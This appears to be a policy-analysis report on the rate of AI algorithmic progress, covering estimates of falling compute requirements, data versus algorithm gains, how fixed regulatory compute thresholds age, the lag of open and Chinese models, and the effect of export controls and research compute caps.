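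The slopes of the individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less estimated compute. The line is so steep because Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for its score, not because anyone made a huge discovery that week.

Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that such scattered results show that the method is unreliable. He added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models reason for longer, which replaces training compute with inference compute. But the two sides were closer than their argument suggests. Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catching up, and his own forecast for the following year implied a fall of almost 13-fold.

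| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula fitted to text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across model families |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score level, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) around a personal estimate of 20 |
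| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement after reviewing the literature | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while Scher's scores also reflect later training and anything a model learned from the outputs of stronger models. Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put progress at three- to fourfold a year: the 2024 study, a guess by Dario Amodei, and a calculation from falling prices. But prices reflect the cost of running models, not of training them, so the price calculation does little to confirm the 2024 study's estimate.

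### Better data or better algorithms

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the gain comes from better training data instead.

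In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and the newer recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Together they improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

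Their models were tiny, and their ten benchmarks were fairly easy. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. The experiment is still good evidence that studies of "algorithmic" progress have also been measuring improvements in data, but it is weak evidence about how much algorithms and data each contribute in a frontier model.

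Whether progress comes from algorithms or data affects how fast capabilities spread, because anyone can copy a published algorithm but a company can keep its data to itself. Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that catching up could slow substantially if the leading companies kept their innovations from spreading, though smaller developers would still catch up eventually as long as the field shared some progress.

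### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and found that most had saved less than half of the compute. All the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to less than 100-fold.

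They found a likely explanation when they varied the size of the models. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a 7.9-fold advantage over the older LSTM at a modest level of performance, but a 29-fold advantage at a higher level that took more compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the advantage reached 352-fold. The change from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, the changes to the Transformer and to Chinchilla's advice account for 88% of that gain.

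If these findings are right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions came from applying more compute to a few old ones. The measured rate of progress then depends on the model chosen for comparison. For example, in a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, which gives a rate of progress of zero.

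The weak point of the 352-fold estimate is the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. The previous section showed how widely equally good fits can diverge over a much shorter extrapolation. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than the estimate of how large that advantage was in 2023.

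### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the training compute that a dangerous capability requires at the time. The table shows the compute needed for the same capability three years later. The last column gives the training time on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation. The original run would have taken almost eight years on these chips.

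| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | 17 hours |

All three results are also below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute needed for the capability would fall below that threshold after about two years if progress were threefold a year, and after ten months if it were 16-fold.

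The last row is the least credible. Several of Scher's lines cover less than nine months, so the row extends a brief, rapid fall over three years. It also depends on the gains carrying over to a run 4,000 times smaller, which Gundlach and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt. Even the oldest estimate is too imprecise for setting a threshold. The 2024 study's original interval runs from 3.9 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, so it cannot show whether the capability would still be above the European threshold.

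One remedy would be to set the threshold in "effective compute", a measure mentioned in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that multiplies actual compute by the gain in efficiency. But a regulator would have to estimate that gain. The rates in the table imply a factor of between 27 and 4,096 after three years, and every developer near the threshold would have a reason to dispute the regulator's estimate.

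A regulator could apply Scher's method to the capability it is worried about instead of estimating a general rate. Each year, it would look for the model that passes the relevant test with the least training compute. This would show directly how far the compute needed for that capability had fallen below the threshold, provided that somebody tests models trained with much less compute than the threshold.

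### How far open and Chinese models trail

The most intuitive measure of a lag is the time a follower takes to reach the leader's earlier score. In Scher's data, the American model Grok 4 reached 65 points on 9 July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model with published weights, did so 82 days later. Epoch AI likewise says DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 after a few months. But Scher's data omits models without a compute estimate, including many closed ones. If one of them reached 65 points before Grok 4, the true lag was longer.

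If the follower has not yet reached the leader's score, the analyst has to convert the gap in scores into months using the recent rate of progress. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so a gap of 0.2 units corresponds to 4.4 months. If progress sped up to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, as one of the paper's fits suggests, the same gap would be 3.5 months. The evidence for that change is weak, because the method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

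The effect can be larger for a single skill, such as cyber, where AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was behind. If a model's time horizon on cyber tasks is a quarter of the leader's, it is two doublings behind. With no change in either model, that gap would be 16 months at the 8-month doubling time AISI estimated in 2025, but just over 9 months at the revised figure of 4.7 months.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tasks. An index that gives little weight to software engineering and cybersecurity, DeepSeek's weakest subjects in CAISI's comparison, will show a shorter lag. Measuring from release dates can also understate the lag, because a company may use a model internally, or offer it only to selected partners, long before the public can test it.

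The lag of open models is also different from the lag of Chinese models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American model with published weights, can shorten the open lag without changing the Chinese one. The open lag is the relevant one for a government worried about misuse by people anywhere in the world, while the Chinese lag matters more for export controls.

### From a lag to a verdict on export controls

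Judging the chip controls by the size of the Chinese lag requires comparing that lag with how far Chinese models would trail if the United States had never restricted chips. People often skip this comparison and conclude that the controls have failed if the lag is short, or are working if it persists.

The *Rosetta Stone* formula gives a rough estimate of how far the controls could set Chinese developers back. Suppose the controls leave them with a tenth of the training compute they would otherwise use. With k = 0.168, this lowers a model's position by 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, or about 8 months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The values of k from the three Llama families give 6 to 10 months. Even a tenfold cut in compute would therefore add less than a year to the lag of China's best model. A lag of 8 months could be due entirely to the controls or entirely to other causes.

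A comparison with the years before the controls would help, but the controls began in October 2022 and Scher's data starts in March 2023. Another option is to look at developers that also trail the leaders but can buy any chip, such as Meta. Its Llama 3 405B took far more compute than DeepSeek's V3 without being clearly better, so access to chips is clearly not the only factor. But the comparison cannot show what DeepSeek would have built with Meta's chips.

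Export controls also take time to have an effect, because chips remain useful for years. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the United States had stopped sales of the H800s used to train it, and Huawei was still drawing on stocks of foreign memory in 2026. A lag measured in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the later rules. The effect of the controls should grow as old chips wear out and American companies install faster ones, unless Chinese production catches up.

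Smuggling and renting computing power abroad also narrow the gap. A short lag may therefore show that the government enforced the controls badly or left loopholes, which is as much an argument for fixing the controls as for dropping them. The lag reflects the controls as they operated, along with everything else that affected Chinese developers.

Distillation makes the lag even harder to interpret. A developer that learns from a rival's answers, as MiniMax reportedly did from Claude's, needs less compute to get close to that rival, but Ho notes that distillation does not by itself take a developer beyond the model it learns from. If distillation explains much of the catching up, Chinese developers could stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead, and restricting access to American models' outputs might widen the gap more than restricting chips. Ho also cites researcher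 Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation is not the whole explanation.

Even if the controls barely changed how far the best Chinese model lags behind, they could limit how many large models Chinese companies train at once and how many people those companies serve.

### The compute behind new algorithms

If better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, a government might try to slow the discovery of those algorithms by limiting researchers' compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no calculation, although some of them needed many chips for a short time.

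Barnett finds that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, a finding that is inconvenient for MIRI, where he works. He recommends combining caps with legal and other measures.

Counting innovations gives each one equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two of them. A strict compute cap would have allowed the Transformer paper but not the training of Chinchilla, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It would also have hidden much of the Transformer's advantage, which becomes large only at scale. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large compute budgets because their budgets were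 growing. Under a cap, they might have looked for methods that work well with small budgets.

Compute requirements are also rising, and grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute. If this growth continues, Barnett expects a typical innovation in 2028 to take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow progress. Such a cap would still be far below the compute companies used to train their leading models in 2025.

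Barnett also infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware. This is convincing for any single experiment, since even 1,000 H100s would be a tiny share of China's chips. But his figures cover only published experiments, and most ideas fail. A chip shortage can therefore slow a company's research by limiting how many ideas it can try, even if it has enough chips to test any one of them.
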